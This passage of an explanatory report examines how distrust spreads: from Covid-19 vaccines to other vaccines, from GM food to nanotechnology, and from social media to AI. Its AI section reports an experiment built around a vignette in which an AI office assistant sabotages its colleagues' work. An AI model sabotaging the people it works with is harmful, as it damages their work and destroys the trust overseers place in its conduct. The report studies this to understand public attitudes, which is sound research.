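Researchers have studied the next step, the spread of distrust from Covid-19 vaccines to other vaccines, much more directly. The affected vaccines were often older. Americans had decades of experience with flu and measles vaccines by 2020, but the dispute over Covid-19 could still change how they saw those vaccines.

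Lunz Trujillo, Green and colleagues (2024), in *COVID-19 Spillover Effects onto General Vaccine Attitudes*, argue that opinions about one vaccine are likely to spread to others if that vaccine is constantly in the news, arouses strong feelings and resembles the others. People's reasons for their opinions should matter too. The objection that a Covid-19 vaccine is too new does not apply to the measles vaccine, but the belief that nobody should have to take a vaccine is also a reason to oppose requiring measles vaccination for school. Arguments in favour of vaccination can spread in the same way, since a duty to protect other people applies to flu as well as to Covid-19.

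Lunz Trujillo and colleagues measured general scepticism about vaccines in online surveys from July 2020 to March 2022, most of them with more than 20,000 American adults. They used a scale from 0 to 12, based on questions about safety, testing and side effects. The average stayed close to 4 from December 2020 onwards, but partisan differences grew. Democrats and independents became less sceptical over the whole period, while Republicans ended it about where they had started. Between June 2021 and March 2022 scepticism rose among Republicans, even those who had received two doses of a Covid-19 vaccine.

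Different people answered most of these surveys, so the best test comes from the 397 who answered the questions on scepticism in both December 2020 and March 2022. Those who said at the start that they were likely to get a Covid-19 vaccine later became less sceptical of vaccines in general, compared with those who said they were unlikely to. This was still true after Lunz Trujillo and colleagues allowed for party, age, education and other traits. Being a Republican predicted a shift towards scepticism about as strongly as being unwilling to get a Covid-19 vaccine did.

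This order of events fits spillover, but there is also evidence of influence in the other direction. Among 202 people, those who were more sceptical of vaccines in general in December 2020 later became less willing to get a Covid-19 vaccine. The two opinions probably reinforced each other. The surveys also began after the pandemic had started, so they cannot show how far opinions had already moved.

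Intentions to get a flu shot also diverged by party between the winters of 2020–21 and 2021–22, rising among Democrats, falling among Republicans and hardly changing among independents.

Lunz Trujillo and colleagues also asked about two vaccines that were still in clinical trials, since people would have few settled opinions about them. After allowing for several other traits, including the belief that childhood vaccines cause autism, they found that people who refused Covid-19 vaccination were 41 percentage points more likely to refuse a Lyme disease vaccine and 20 points more likely to refuse a personalised cancer vaccine.

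The Lyme figure is large, but it is weak evidence of spillover. It comes from April 2020, when there was no Covid-19 vaccine, so people were giving their opinions of two hypothetical vaccines. A general wariness of new vaccines would explain why their answers matched. The question about cancer vaccines is more informative because it dates from September 2021, after people had accepted or refused a Covid-19 vaccine. The same wariness could still account for some of the result.

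In an experiment within the surveys, reminding people of Covid-19 vaccine mandates increased their support for childhood vaccines and for school vaccination requirements. If anger over the Covid-19 mandates had spread to all mandates, the reminder should have reduced support. But the effects varied between versions of the message, and Lunz Trujillo and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive, so it is still unclear how opinions spread from one vaccine to another.

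### Why the two parties moved apart

In *Attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines may have "spilled over" to other, unrelated vaccines*, LaCour and Bell (2024) had a survey from before the pandemic, which Lunz Trujillo and colleagues lacked. They had asked 165 Americans about flu, chickenpox, HPV (a virus that can cause cancer) and MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccines in August 2018. In April 2023 they asked 243 different people the same questions, along with new ones about Covid-19 vaccines. Opinions of the older vaccines had improved overall. Liberals seemed to have become more favourable to them and conservatives less so.

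Nobody had asked the 2018 group about politics, which is the weak point of the comparison. LaCour and Bell instead used an algorithm to sort people into likely liberals and likely conservatives by age, sex, race, education and where they grew up. Any sorting mistakes would have mixed the two groups, making the political gap in 2018 look too small and the later change look too large. Moderates cause a similar problem, because the algorithm put them in one group or the other in 2018, whereas LaCour and Bell left them out of the comparison in 2023. The conservative groups were also small, with roughly 40 people in the first survey and 55 in the second. LaCour and Bell rightly call the result tentative.

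An earlier study by Fridman and colleagues, which LaCour and Bell cite, found that conservatives became more negative about vaccines during the pandemic but that liberals did not change. All three studies found that the political gap widened, but they differ on which group changed. Lunz Trujillo and colleagues saw most of the change among Democrats, while LaCour and Bell saw change on both sides.

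The Covid-19 vaccines had the same safety record for everyone, so the record alone cannot explain why opinions of other vaccines moved in opposite directions. Party affected which politicians and news outlets people listened to, and therefore what they believed about the record. LaCour and Bell note that Donald Trump played down the virus and that conservative media questioned whether the vaccines were safe or necessary. Religious leaders similarly influenced how people interpreted the scandals in Nigeria and Pakistan. In the United States, though, some people listened to leaders who praised the vaccines, and their trust could spread to other vaccines. If half the population becomes more favourable to other vaccines and the other half becomes less favourable by the same amount, the national average will show no spillover.

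### Trust in the health agencies

Trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the agency that recommends vaccines, also came to depend on people's political party and then on who ran the agency. The figures below are from the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*. The 2020 figures measure trust in the CDC, while the later ones measure trust in its information on vaccines.

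| Date | Democrats who trusted the CDC | Republicans who trusted the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | About 85% | About 85% |
| April 2025 | About 70% | 51% |
| January 2026 | 55% | 43% |

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. Republicans' trust in the FDA on vaccines rose from 42% in 2023 to 52% by April 2025, according to NewsNation's *Fewer than half of Americans trust FDA, CDC to do their job*, while Democrats' trust fell. The CDC had recommended vaccinating all children against 17 diseases, and in January 2026 it cut that number to 11, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*. KFF (2026) found that Democrats' trust in the CDC's vaccine information dropped by 9 points in a few months.

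Many of these Democrats presumably distrusted the CDC because it was recommending too few vaccines. Distrust of an agency is therefore a poor measure of distrust of its products, and some of it can disappear or shift to the other party's supporters when the government changes. Industry ratings may also depend on who is in power. Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings* found in 2025 that partisans usually rate business more highly when their party holds the presidency, and the drug industry's positive rating rose by eight points that year.

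### Vaccination rates and mRNA policy

MMR vaccination among US children starting kindergarten fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25, according to the CDC. Over the same period, the share with an exemption from at least one required vaccine rose from 2.5% to 3.6%. Even if every additional exemption covered MMR, exemptions would account for only 1.1 points of the 2.7-point fall. Missed check-ups and incomplete paperwork may explain some of the rest. Distrust carried over from Covid-19 is a plausible reason for the rise in exemptions, but the national figures do not include parents' politics or their opinions of Covid-19 vaccines.

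In policy, a judgement about Covid-19 vaccines has more clearly affected other products. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), which gives the body's cells temporary instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus. In August 2025 Kennedy's department began to wind down 22 projects for developing mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. He said these vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and flu. Some of the projects were for flu vaccines that the public had never used, so they were included partly because they shared a technology with Covid-19 vaccines. But Kennedy had campaigned against other vaccines for years before the pandemic, so spillover does not fully explain his decision.

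The department said the decision did not affect other uses of mRNA, such as experimental cancer treatments. The public may not make that distinction. Lunz Trujillo and colleagues had told people that personalised cancer vaccines used mRNA and asked them to suppose that the FDA had found the vaccines safe and effective. Independents who had not been vaccinated against Covid-19 were still 2.5 times as likely as vaccinated independents to say they would refuse one.

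## Genetically modified food and nanotechnology

Scientists and governments expected distrust of genetically modified (GM) food to spread to nanotechnology and tried to prevent it, whereas researchers looked for spillover from the Kano trial and OxyContin after the event. European consumers had rejected GM food in the late 1990s, and within a few years many people developing or regulating nanotechnology feared the same reaction. They set up inquiries and public discussions before most consumers had heard of the technology. People who dislike GM food tend to be warier of nanotechnology, but no large public backlash followed.

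### Mad cows and modified soya

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", destroys the brains of cattle. In May 1990 researchers at Bristol University reported a similar disease in a cat, which suggested that BSE might pass between species. That year Britain's agriculture minister, John Gummer, insisted that beef was safe and fed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger to prove it, according to The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy*. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people, some of whom had already died. A public inquiry later cleared ministers of lying, but its chairman, Lord Phillips, said they had failed to give the public a balanced picture of the risk, The Independent reported. The reassurances left people feeling betrayed, according to the Health Foundation's summary of the inquiry.

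The first shipments of GM crops arrived within months of that announcement. Greenpeace protested against a cargo of GM soya from the American company Monsanto in mid-1996, and Dutch protests began that autumn when GM maize reached Rotterdam. The British government was now telling shoppers that a new food was safe, just after its assurances about beef had proved wrong. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but the same people were vouching for the food in both cases.

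Europeans had other reasons to object to GM food. For *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues interviewed ten scientists, officials, campaigners and others involved in the British controversy. Official advisers had assessed the direct risks of each GM crop separately. Many people were more worried about corporate control of food, the loss of choice and whether GM crops were unnatural, and assurances of safety did not address those worries. Others saw no benefit to themselves. *Revisiting public debate on Genetic Modification and Genetically Modified Organisms*, by Hanssen, Dijkstra and colleagues, cites a 2010 survey in which about 30% of the Dutch supported genetic modification in food but 70% supported it in medicine, where the benefits are easier to see.

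It is hard to tell how much BSE added to distrust of genetically modified food. Its timing and the similar assurances officials gave about both make it a likely cause of the British reaction in particular. But European confidence in biotechnology declined steadily throughout the 1990s, so BSE probably sped up a change that was already under way.

After the nuclear disputes of the 1970s, British agencies developed elaborate ways to calculate the probability of specific mishaps, and European governments applied the same approach to GM crops in 1990. John Beringer, who had chaired the British advisory committee, told Kearnes and colleagues that approving one insect-resistant crop was easy because a single variety would cover little land and harm few birds. If every farmer planted such crops, the effect could be enormous, but nobody had a way to add up the effects of separate approvals. Kearnes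 and colleagues describe regulators as tending to "fight the last war" and warn against doing the same with nanotechnology.

### Preparing for the next revolt

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, usually below 100 nanometres. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Familiar substances can behave differently at this size, which makes them useful in sunscreens, medicines and food packaging but may also make them toxic in new ways.

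Nanotechnology was being compared with GM food by 2003, when the chemist Vicki Colvin told the US Congress that public opinion of GM food had gone from "wow" to "yuck" and that nanotechnologists should learn from this. That year the campaign organisation ETC Group called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. In *Avoiding a nanotech backlash*, Pincock reported a 2004 warning by the British think tank Demos that companies had not learned the lessons of GM and would face a similar backlash unless public debate began earlier.

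The British government had meanwhile asked the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of big business, thought the science minister wanted eminent scientists to declare the technology safe and so "park" the controversy. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) described many benefits but called for public debate, controls on exposure to nanoparticles and immediate research into their effects on health and the environment. It also recommended that regulators treat a substance in nano form as a new chemical, even if they had already approved it in its ordinary form.

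Officials had handled BSE in nearly the opposite way. The inquiry found that a "consuming fear of provoking an irrational public scare" shaped what they told people, according to The Telegraph. That fear led them to play down what they didn't know, whereas with nanotechnology the same fear helped persuade scientists to publish their uncertainties before anyone had been hurt.

Researchers and governments also tried "upstream" public engagement, discussing a technology with ordinary people while its developers could still change course. These discussions were meant to cover not only whether the technology was safe, but also who needed it, who would own it and who would pay if it went wrong. *Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions and Communication* (Pidgeon, Harthorn and Satterfield, 2011) cites a review of 18 such projects in Europe and North America. In an early American project, most participants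 still thought after several hours of discussion that the benefits outweighed the risks. Participants elsewhere were more ambivalent, and some doubted that government and industry would look after the public's interests.

Labelling was the other main proposal. Since December 2014 the European Union has required food companies to mark nano-sized ingredients on the label. NC State's *Public Wants Labels for Food Nanotech* describes a US study in which about 60% of those who answered a follow-up survey would pay 5 to 25% more for food that was either labelled or free of nanotechnology. But a label can also look like a warning. Pidgeon and colleagues describe an exploratory study by Siegrist and Keller in which labels made people see more risk and less benefit in the same products. Labelling, which was meant to avoid a repeat of the GM dispute, could therefore create some suspicion of nanotechnology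 in food.

### Three surveys

The best-known evidence of spillover from GM food is a 2018 analysis by Akin, Yeo and colleagues of a representative survey of nearly 3,000 American adults. They told respondents that some scientists opposed labels on nanotechnology products as confusing and expensive, while others thought consumers had a right to know. They then asked how much respondents agreed that these products should be labeled. People who saw more risk in GM organisms were more likely to want labels, while those who thought GM organisms beneficial were less likely to want them, even if they saw little benefit in nanotechnology itself. The strength of the link between opinions of GM organisms and support for labels also varied with how much people deferred to scientists.

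In a university press release, *Public opinion on GMOs might impact similar technologies in stores* (2018), Akin said that people who group the two technologies together may be judging nanotechnology by "past beliefs, instead of the facts" and missing out on effective products. This claim goes further than the survey's findings, because a person who wants a label may still buy the product, and someone who believes in a right to know what is in a product will want labels on both kinds for that reason alone.

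Ho, Goh and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,000 residents of Singapore for *Past debates, fresh impact on nano-enabled food*. The 305 who had an unfavourable attitude to GM food also tended to dislike nano-enabled food, which contains tiny additives that improve its flavour, nutrition or shelf life.

Ho and colleagues also compared how people with favourable and unfavourable views of GM food responded to the media. They were testing a theory that people who follow news about nano-food assume that others see it too and are influenced by it, and that this assumption affects their own attitudes, their sense of what is normal, and so whether they intend to eat the food. The theory held in general, but the effects differed between the two groups. According to *Unfavourable attitudes toward genetically modified food predict negative feelings* (2020), another university press release, people hostile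 to food technology may not start eating such food when they see others do so. An old opinion may therefore affect both people's initial attitude to a new technology and their response to later information, much as existing trust did in the surveys on the nuclear industry and the food supply.

The third survey seems to contradict the other two. Jennifer Kuzma and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,117 American consumers and concluded that people view GM food and nano-food differently. NC State's *Public Response to New Technologies in Food Depends on the Type* reports these contrasts:

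| Characteristic of the consumer | GM food | Nano-food |
|---|---|---|
| Wants labels | No more or less willing to buy it | Less willing to buy it |
| Trusts the government to manage it | More likely to want restrictions | No link with wanting restrictions |
| Is a woman | More likely to prefer labels | No apparent difference |
| Is more religious | More willing to buy it | No apparent difference |

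Kuzma thinks that values and moral judgements play a larger part in opinions of GM food.

### How all three can be right

Akin's and Ho's teams asked whether people who think badly of genetically modified food also tend to think badly of nanotechnology. Kuzma's team asked what other factors are associated with each opinion. Two opinions can be related and still have partly different causes, just as taller people tend to be heavier even though diet affects weight much more than it affects height.

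The differences in the table are only weak evidence against spillover, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that opinions of GM food and nano-food have a correlation of 0.4, due entirely to spillover, and that religious people are slightly more favourable to GM food than others, by 0.2 standard deviations. Spillover would then make them more favourable to nano-food by only 0.08 standard deviations (0.4 × 0.2). In a survey of 1,117 people, half of them religious, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 0.06, so the usual significance test would miss a true difference of 0.08 about three times in four. Kuzma's findings on religion and gender are therefore evidence that people do not simply apply their opinion of GM food to nano-food, but they are compatible with moderate spillover.

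Her finding on labels even slightly supports Akin's case. Wanting labels on GM food did not predict whether people would buy it, so it is a poor sign of distrust. But people who wanted labels on nano-food more were less willing to buy it, which suggests that Akin's question measured some wariness as well as belief in a right to know.

### A correlation with other explanations

None of these surveys can show that opinions of GM food caused opinions of nanotechnology. Akin and colleagues claim only "preliminary support" for spillover, and Ho said that her result could come from a general rejection of food made with technology. Such a rejection would lower opinions of both technologies, and there is independent evidence that it exists. *Consumer Response to Novel Foods*, a review of research on why people accept or refuse unfamiliar foods, describes a general fear of new food technologies that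 can put people off gene editing, 3D-printed food and nanotechnology. In Hanssen and colleagues' survey of 1,208 Dutch adults, people's attitude to science and technology as a whole was among the best predictors of their opinion of genetic modification.

*Imagining nanotechnology* (Gaskell, Ten Eyck and colleagues, 2005) found that 50% of Americans but only 29% of Europeans thought nanotechnology would improve their way of life. This gap may not be spillover from Europeans' recent rejection of GM food, because they were also less optimistic than Americans about eight better-known technologies. Europeans were also much less sure about nanotechnology than Americans were, but hardly more hostile to it. 53% of Europeans and 35% of Americans said they did not know, which leaves 18% and 15% for all other answers.

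The two technologies also differ in ways that could weaken any spillover. Genetic modification alters living things, whereas nanotechnology is used in products as different as tennis rackets and cancer drugs. According to Nanowerk's *More people likely to accept nanotechnology than GM, say researchers* (2008), the Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist predicted that nano-foods would meet less resistance because they do not involve altering genes and so seem more natural. In discussion groups in Britain and the United States, Pidgeon and colleagues found that people judged nanotechnology by their idea of "new technology" in general, which they saw as mostly good for society. People who have no opinion of nanotechnology may therefore base one on their view of technology as a whole rather than their view of GM food.

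People are generally well disposed toward nanotechnology, but less so when it is used in food. *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* reports a survey in which 84.8% of the public saw a risk in using nanotechnology in food, compared with 70.8% for medicines and 63.8% for pesticides. Only 20% of the business respondents saw a risk in food. According to the review *Consumer acceptance of and willingness to pay for food nanotechnology*, Swiss consumers were reluctant to buy nano-foods even when the foods had clear health benefits. Distrust carried over from GM food would explain this pattern, since GM technology was also used in food. But people may also be more careful about anything they swallow, which would fit the finding that the Swiss objected less to nanotechnology in packaging than in the food itself.

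### The experts' own fear

Arie Rip, a philosopher of science at the University of Twente, thought that nanotechnologists were worrying about a hostile public that they had mainly imagined, and he called this worry "nanophobia-phobia". *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006) treats their expectation of a public revolt as a "folk theory", a belief that draws on some experience and guides what people do but that nobody has checked systematically.

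Rip objected first that genetic engineering had vocal critics from the 1970s, so the public never went from "wow" to "yuck" in the way Colvin described. He also doubted that the public was as fearful as insiders assumed. The physicist Richard Jones wrote in his blog post *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists* that many insiders dreaded a film of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's thriller about murderous swarms of tiny machines. Yet according to *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006), another blog post on Rip's article, more of the book's readers came away interested in nanotechnology and positive about it than the reverse. This is weak evidence, because people who choose to read a techno-thriller may be unusually fond of technology. Rip's own research from 1982, which is stronger evidence, found that the public was less enthusiastic about chemistry than chemists were, but also much less negative than chemists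 expected.

Scientists working on nanotechnology were more concerned than the general public about some of its risks to health and the environment, according to Nanowerk (2007). Researchers nevertheless continued to compare nanotechnology with GM food. In *Factors influencing societal response of nanotechnology*, Gupta, Fischer and colleagues (2012) gave GM food in Europe as an example of a technology that failed largely because of how society responded to it. They warned that the benefits of nanotechnology might also be lost if public acceptance was not adequately addressed.

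Such expectations have effects even if they are wrong. Gupta and colleagues point out that experts' views of what the public will accept are likely to influence which products reach the market. A food company that expects a boycott may drop a nano-sized additive before any shopper has objected to it. The reaction to GM food would then have held back nanotechnology without changing consumers' opinions of it. This kind of spillover works through developers and regulators, so consumer surveys cannot detect it, and nobody seems to have measured how many products it stopped. Lawmakers later reasoned in a similar way from social media to AI.

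### Why no large backlash came

In 2011 Pidgeon and colleagues suggested that nanotechnology might be an "attenuated hazard", one that worries people less than one might expect from its risks. They cite a review of 22 studies of public opinion from 2002 to 2009. In the 11 surveys with comparable questions, more than 51% of respondents said they knew nothing about nanotechnology. In seven of the nine surveys that asked people to weigh benefits against risks, opinion favoured the benefits, although on average 44% of respondents were unsure.

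These figures make it unlikely that public engagement calmed the population directly. Even if each of the 18 projects had involved 500 people, only 9,000 people across two continents would have taken part, and most other people had never heard of the debate. Engagement might still have worked through organisations such as Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund, which stayed in discussion with nanotechnology's developers, in sharp contrast to what had happened with biotechnology. But Kearnes and colleagues found that British campaign groups had mostly followed public unease about GM crops rather than created it, so keeping those groups in discussion may not have made much difference.

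Nanotechnology also never had a crisis like BSE. Friedman and Egolf, whose study of British and American newspapers Pidgeon and colleagues summarise, found very little coverage of its health and environmental risks between 2000 and 2009, and no accident large enough to keep the subject in the news. Without such an event, people may have had no occasion to express distrust carried over from GM food. Friedman and Egolf suggest that low awareness could make distrust worse if something did go wrong, because people would learn about the technology and its dangers at the same time. As with the bomb and nuclear power, the idea that distrust is lying dormant is hard to refute as long as nothing goes wrong.

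Researchers could get better evidence on the effects of engagement by comparing opinion before and after the programmes in countries that ran many and countries that ran few. For spillover, they could remind a random half of respondents about GM food before asking about nanotechnology. Campaigns can also serve as natural experiments. In 2012 Californians voted on whether to require labels on GM food, after months of advertising that people in most other states did not see. If opinions of GM food spread to nanotechnology, Californians' views of nanotechnology should have changed more than other Americans' over those months. Testing this would require surveys from before and after the campaign.

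Gene editing, which makes small, precise changes to DNA, is a harder test of inherited distrust because it resembles genetic modification far more closely than nanotechnology does. *Programmable nanocarriers for precision plant engineering* reports a 2025 South Korean survey of 1,055 people in which 70% were ready to buy gene-edited products, considerably more than had accepted GM products in the past. The Dutch made a similar distinction in 2010, when only about 30% supported genetic modification in food but 48% wanted work to continue on apples that had received genes from wild apples. The questions were worded differently, and 46% of the Dutch still opposed the work on apples. Even so, the results suggest that distrust of GM food does not spread easily to similar technologies.

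## Social media and public trust in AI

By the time OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Americans had lost much of their confidence in Facebook and other large technology companies. Some of those companies now make AI, and chatbots, like social networks, collect a great deal of personal information, so Americans may have carried some of their distrust over privacy to AI. But most of their complaints about AI are about AI itself, and companies known for AI have better reputations than companies known for social media.

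### How far confidence fell

Brookings' *How Americans’ confidence in technology firms has dropped* reports two surveys of confidence in institutions. Researchers questioned 5,400 Americans in June and July 2018, then 4,070 between July and October 2021, including 2,370 of the original group. They measured confidence in each institution on a scale from 1 to 4. Average scores for Facebook, Amazon and Google fell by between 13% and 18%, more than for any other institution. Among the institutions in both surveys, Facebook went from third-least trusted to least trusted. Twitter, which the researchers added in 2021, scored even lower.

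Social media was only part of the reason trust fell. Amazon and Google were the second and fourth most trusted institutions in the survey in 2018, but by 2021 they were near the middle. Amazon is mainly a shop, and most people know Google for its search engine, although it also owns YouTube. Confidence in every other institution fell too, so the decline probably also had causes broader than the conduct of technology companies.

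The surveys also began too late to measure the first damage to trust. Critics blamed Facebook for interference in the 2016 presidential election, and in March 2018 newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The Brookings researchers assumed that trust was already low when their surveys began a few months later. They expected trust to recover during the pandemic, when people relied on Amazon for goods and Google for information, but it fell further.

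The researchers suspect that privacy worries explain at least part of the decline. They end by noting that new technologies often enjoy early public goodwill. They warn that this period might be shorter for ChatGPT and other newcomers of the 2020s after what happened to Facebook, Google and Amazon. A shorter period of goodwill would not prove that AI had inherited distrust, though, since AI companies could also lose goodwill quickly through their own mistakes.

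### Which companies people trust

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in the United States each year. The scores below, out of 100, come from two 2024 Axios articles about that year's ranking, *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* and *X vs. Nvidia*.

| Company | Best known for | Reputation score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | 81.2 |
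| Alphabet | Google search | 77.6 |
| Microsoft | Software | 77.5 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 71.8 |
| Reddit | Online forums | 65 |
| ByteDance | TikTok | 60.7 |
| Meta | Facebook and Instagram | 59.6 |
| X | The social network formerly called Twitter | 58.8 |

Axios concluded that disenchantment with social media could hamper these companies' efforts to reinvent themselves as AI innovators. That is plausible, but the scores don't establish it because they rate each company as a whole. Someone might rate Meta poorly because of Instagram's effects on teenagers and have no opinion of Meta's AI.

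The 12-point gap between OpenAI and Meta suggests that most of the distrust caused by social media stayed with the companies that ran the social networks. If social media had turned people against the whole technology industry, OpenAI should have scored nearly as low as Meta. The ranking cannot rule out a smaller effect on other companies, since nobody knows how OpenAI would have scored if Facebook had never existed.

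The 2026 ranking shows a similar pattern. Harris asked 18,523 Americans to rate companies in February and March (Axios, 2026). *Which companies have the best and worst reputations, according to Americans?* (Giles, 2026) reports that TikTok, X and Meta did worse than Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. Amazon and Alphabet, two of the companies that had lost a lot of confidence by 2021, received "very good" scores. The two polls measure different things, so this does not prove that confidence recovered, but the earlier losses evidently did not ruin either company's reputation.

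*The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (The Harris Poll, 2026) placed Nvidia fourth, Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th, the same position OpenAI held in 2024. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was new to the poll, according to The Washington Times (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products, and neither made its name in social media. Any distrust that AI inherited from social media should have affected both about equally, so it cannot explain the 53-place gap between them.

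Part of that gap may come from the poll's method. People rate only companies they say they know at least fairly well, and each company needs only about 325 ratings. If fewer people have heard of Anthropic than of OpenAI, those who rate it may be unusually interested in AI. The companies' own conduct may also matter. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused the Trump administration's demand to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that the refusal affected its score, but any effect would reflect Anthropic's own record.

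### Worries about personal data

The American Customer Satisfaction Index, or ACSI (2026), covered AI platforms for the first time in April 2026. In its press release, Forrest Morgeson, a marketing professor at Michigan State University, said that consumers had spent a decade learning to distrust how social media platforms handle their data, and that AI's privacy scores suggest "they're carrying that skepticism forward".

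The scores fit this interpretation but do not test it. ACSI surveyed 2,711 American adults, and its overall score of 73 out of 100 for AI platforms measures satisfaction. People who gave AI low marks for privacy may have been thinking of social media or of the intimate questions they type into chatbots. To support Morgeson's view, ACSI would need to show that the people who most distrust social media companies with their data also give AI the worst marks for privacy. Even then, a general worry about privacy could explain both opinions.

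AI platforms scored lower than social media for satisfaction, the reverse of their order in the reputation ranking. Both results can hold because people can enjoy Instagram while thinking badly of Meta. Satisfaction also seems to depend little on how a company makes its money. Google, like Meta, earns most of its money from advertising, yet its Gemini scored highest of the AI platforms (76), according to Constellation Research's *AI platform ACSI scores lag airlines, social media and mortgage brokers* (2026). Microsoft's Copilot scored 74, and Claude and ChatGPT scored 73.

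In July 2021, before ChatGPT, when AI had less of a track record of its own, Schepman and Rodway surveyed 300 adults in Britain for *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (2022). They asked how far people agreed with 12 statements about AI's benefits and eight about its dangers. They scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 as the midpoint and higher scores for more favourable views of AI. The average was 3.61 for benefits and 3.14 for dangers. These people were mildly favourable to AI three years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which is evidence against people carrying over much distrust from social media.

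The answers to individual statements are more consistent with Morgeson's view. The least favourable average was 2.72, for "Artificial Intelligence is used to spy on people", so participants leaned towards agreeing with it. They leaned towards disagreeing that AI is sinister (3.33) or might take control of people (3.44). The worry about spying could have carried over from social media, where it was a familiar complaint. But governments and companies were already using AI for surveillance, so people also had a good reason to agree that was unrelated to Facebook. The participants came from an online survey panel and had an average age of 33, so they were probably more at ease with technology than most British people.

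### A general suspicion of corporations

Schepman and Rodway studied what kind of person dislikes AI. They measured distrust of corporations with 13 statements, such as "Corporations are driven by greed". People who were one standard deviation more distrustful of corporations agreed more with statements about AI's dangers, by 0.32 standard deviations, and less with statements about its benefits, by 0.16. These figures allow for age, gender, education, computer skills, personality and trust in other people. Distrust of corporations was the study's strongest predictor of views on AI's dangers.

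The link with AI's dangers is stronger partly because of how the statements are worded. Two of the eight statements about dangers say that organisations use AI unethically and that AI is used to spy on people. Anyone who thinks corporations are greedy is likely to agree with both, whatever they think of the technology. The link with AI's benefits is half as strong, but it is probably a better guide.

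The study is better evidence for a common cause than for spillover. It shows that people who are suspicious of corporations in general tend to have a lower opinion of AI, and the same suspicion would presumably lower their opinion of Facebook. The two explanations can overlap, however, if Facebook's scandals made people more suspicious of all corporations and that suspicion then made them warier of AI. A single survey cannot show whether the suspicion came before or after the scandals. Some people also trust AI more because they distrust human institutions.

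People with little trust in technology companies were no more likely to support regulating AI than people with a lot of trust, according to Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They analysed answers collected in December 2025 from 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support for regulation was strong in all seven countries, and it was higher among those who thought AI risky and those who knew more about it.

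This result counts against the simple story that anger at technology companies turned into demand for AI regulation, but it doesn't rule that story out. The analysis compared people who thought AI equally risky, so it would miss any effect that distrust has by making AI seem riskier. Support for regulation was also so widespread that trust had little room to make a difference. And when people answered the question about technology companies, they may have been thinking of Apple or Samsung rather than social media companies.

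In another part of the study, people chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Proposals to protect people's safety beat proposals to promote innovation by 12 percentage points. Rules written by governments beat rules written by technology firms by only about 3 points, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. The small gap may mean that few people have concluded from social media that technology companies cannot regulate themselves, or that many distrust governments just as much.

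### How distrust spreads from one AI to another

Two sets of experiments have tested how far people blame one AI for what another has done.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In the first, 205 people read a news article about an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care had been cut by the state from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then estimated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average estimate was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

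The later experiments produced similar gaps, mostly between a third and two-thirds of a standard deviation. People who worked or had trained in technology reacted the same way, as did people who scored well on a 16-question test about AI, so ignorance does not seem to be the main explanation.

Longoni and colleagues think that people see algorithms as more alike than human beings are. In an experiment with 502 people, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than human employees, and this accounted statistically for about 70% of the gap between their estimates of failure for a second algorithm and a second person. Another experiment changed this belief by telling some participants that states hired different contractors and that their algorithms had very little in common. These participants rated the second algorithm's chance of failure at 4.64, compared with 5.28 among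 those who weren't told this, and their rating no longer differed reliably from the rating for a person. The gap also disappeared when a human official would make the final decision.

Everyone in these experiments read about a failure. Without a comparison group that didn't, the results can't show how much the bad news lowered people's opinions, since some may already have expected algorithms to make more mistakes. The experiment on contractors makes these prior expectations less likely to be the whole explanation, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted after people read that algorithms differ.

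Manoli and colleagues ran experiments with a proper comparison group, in which an office assistant either sabotaged its colleagues' work or behaved normally. In the second experiment, people who read about normal behaviour by the AI, Ezal, rated AIs in general at 2.51 out of 7 for their tendency to act immorally, while those who read about the sabotage rated them at 3.61. Ezal's own rating was 2.79 points higher after the sabotage, so the effect on AIs in general was about 40% as large. When Ezal was human, the rating of humans in general hardly differed between the two groups (4.05 and 4.15).

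Even after reading about the sabotage, people thought AIs were less likely than humans to act immorally. The "double standard" in the paper's title is that people hold one AI's misconduct against other AIs more readily than they hold one human's against other humans. It does not imply that people think worse of AIs than of humans overall.

These results matter most for earned distrust. They suggest that a careful AI company can lose trust because of a careless one, particularly among people who know little about either. Participants in the experiments had no company names to go by, and the large gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in the reputation ranking suggests that people make finer distinctions when they know the companies.

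### From a news feed to a chatbot

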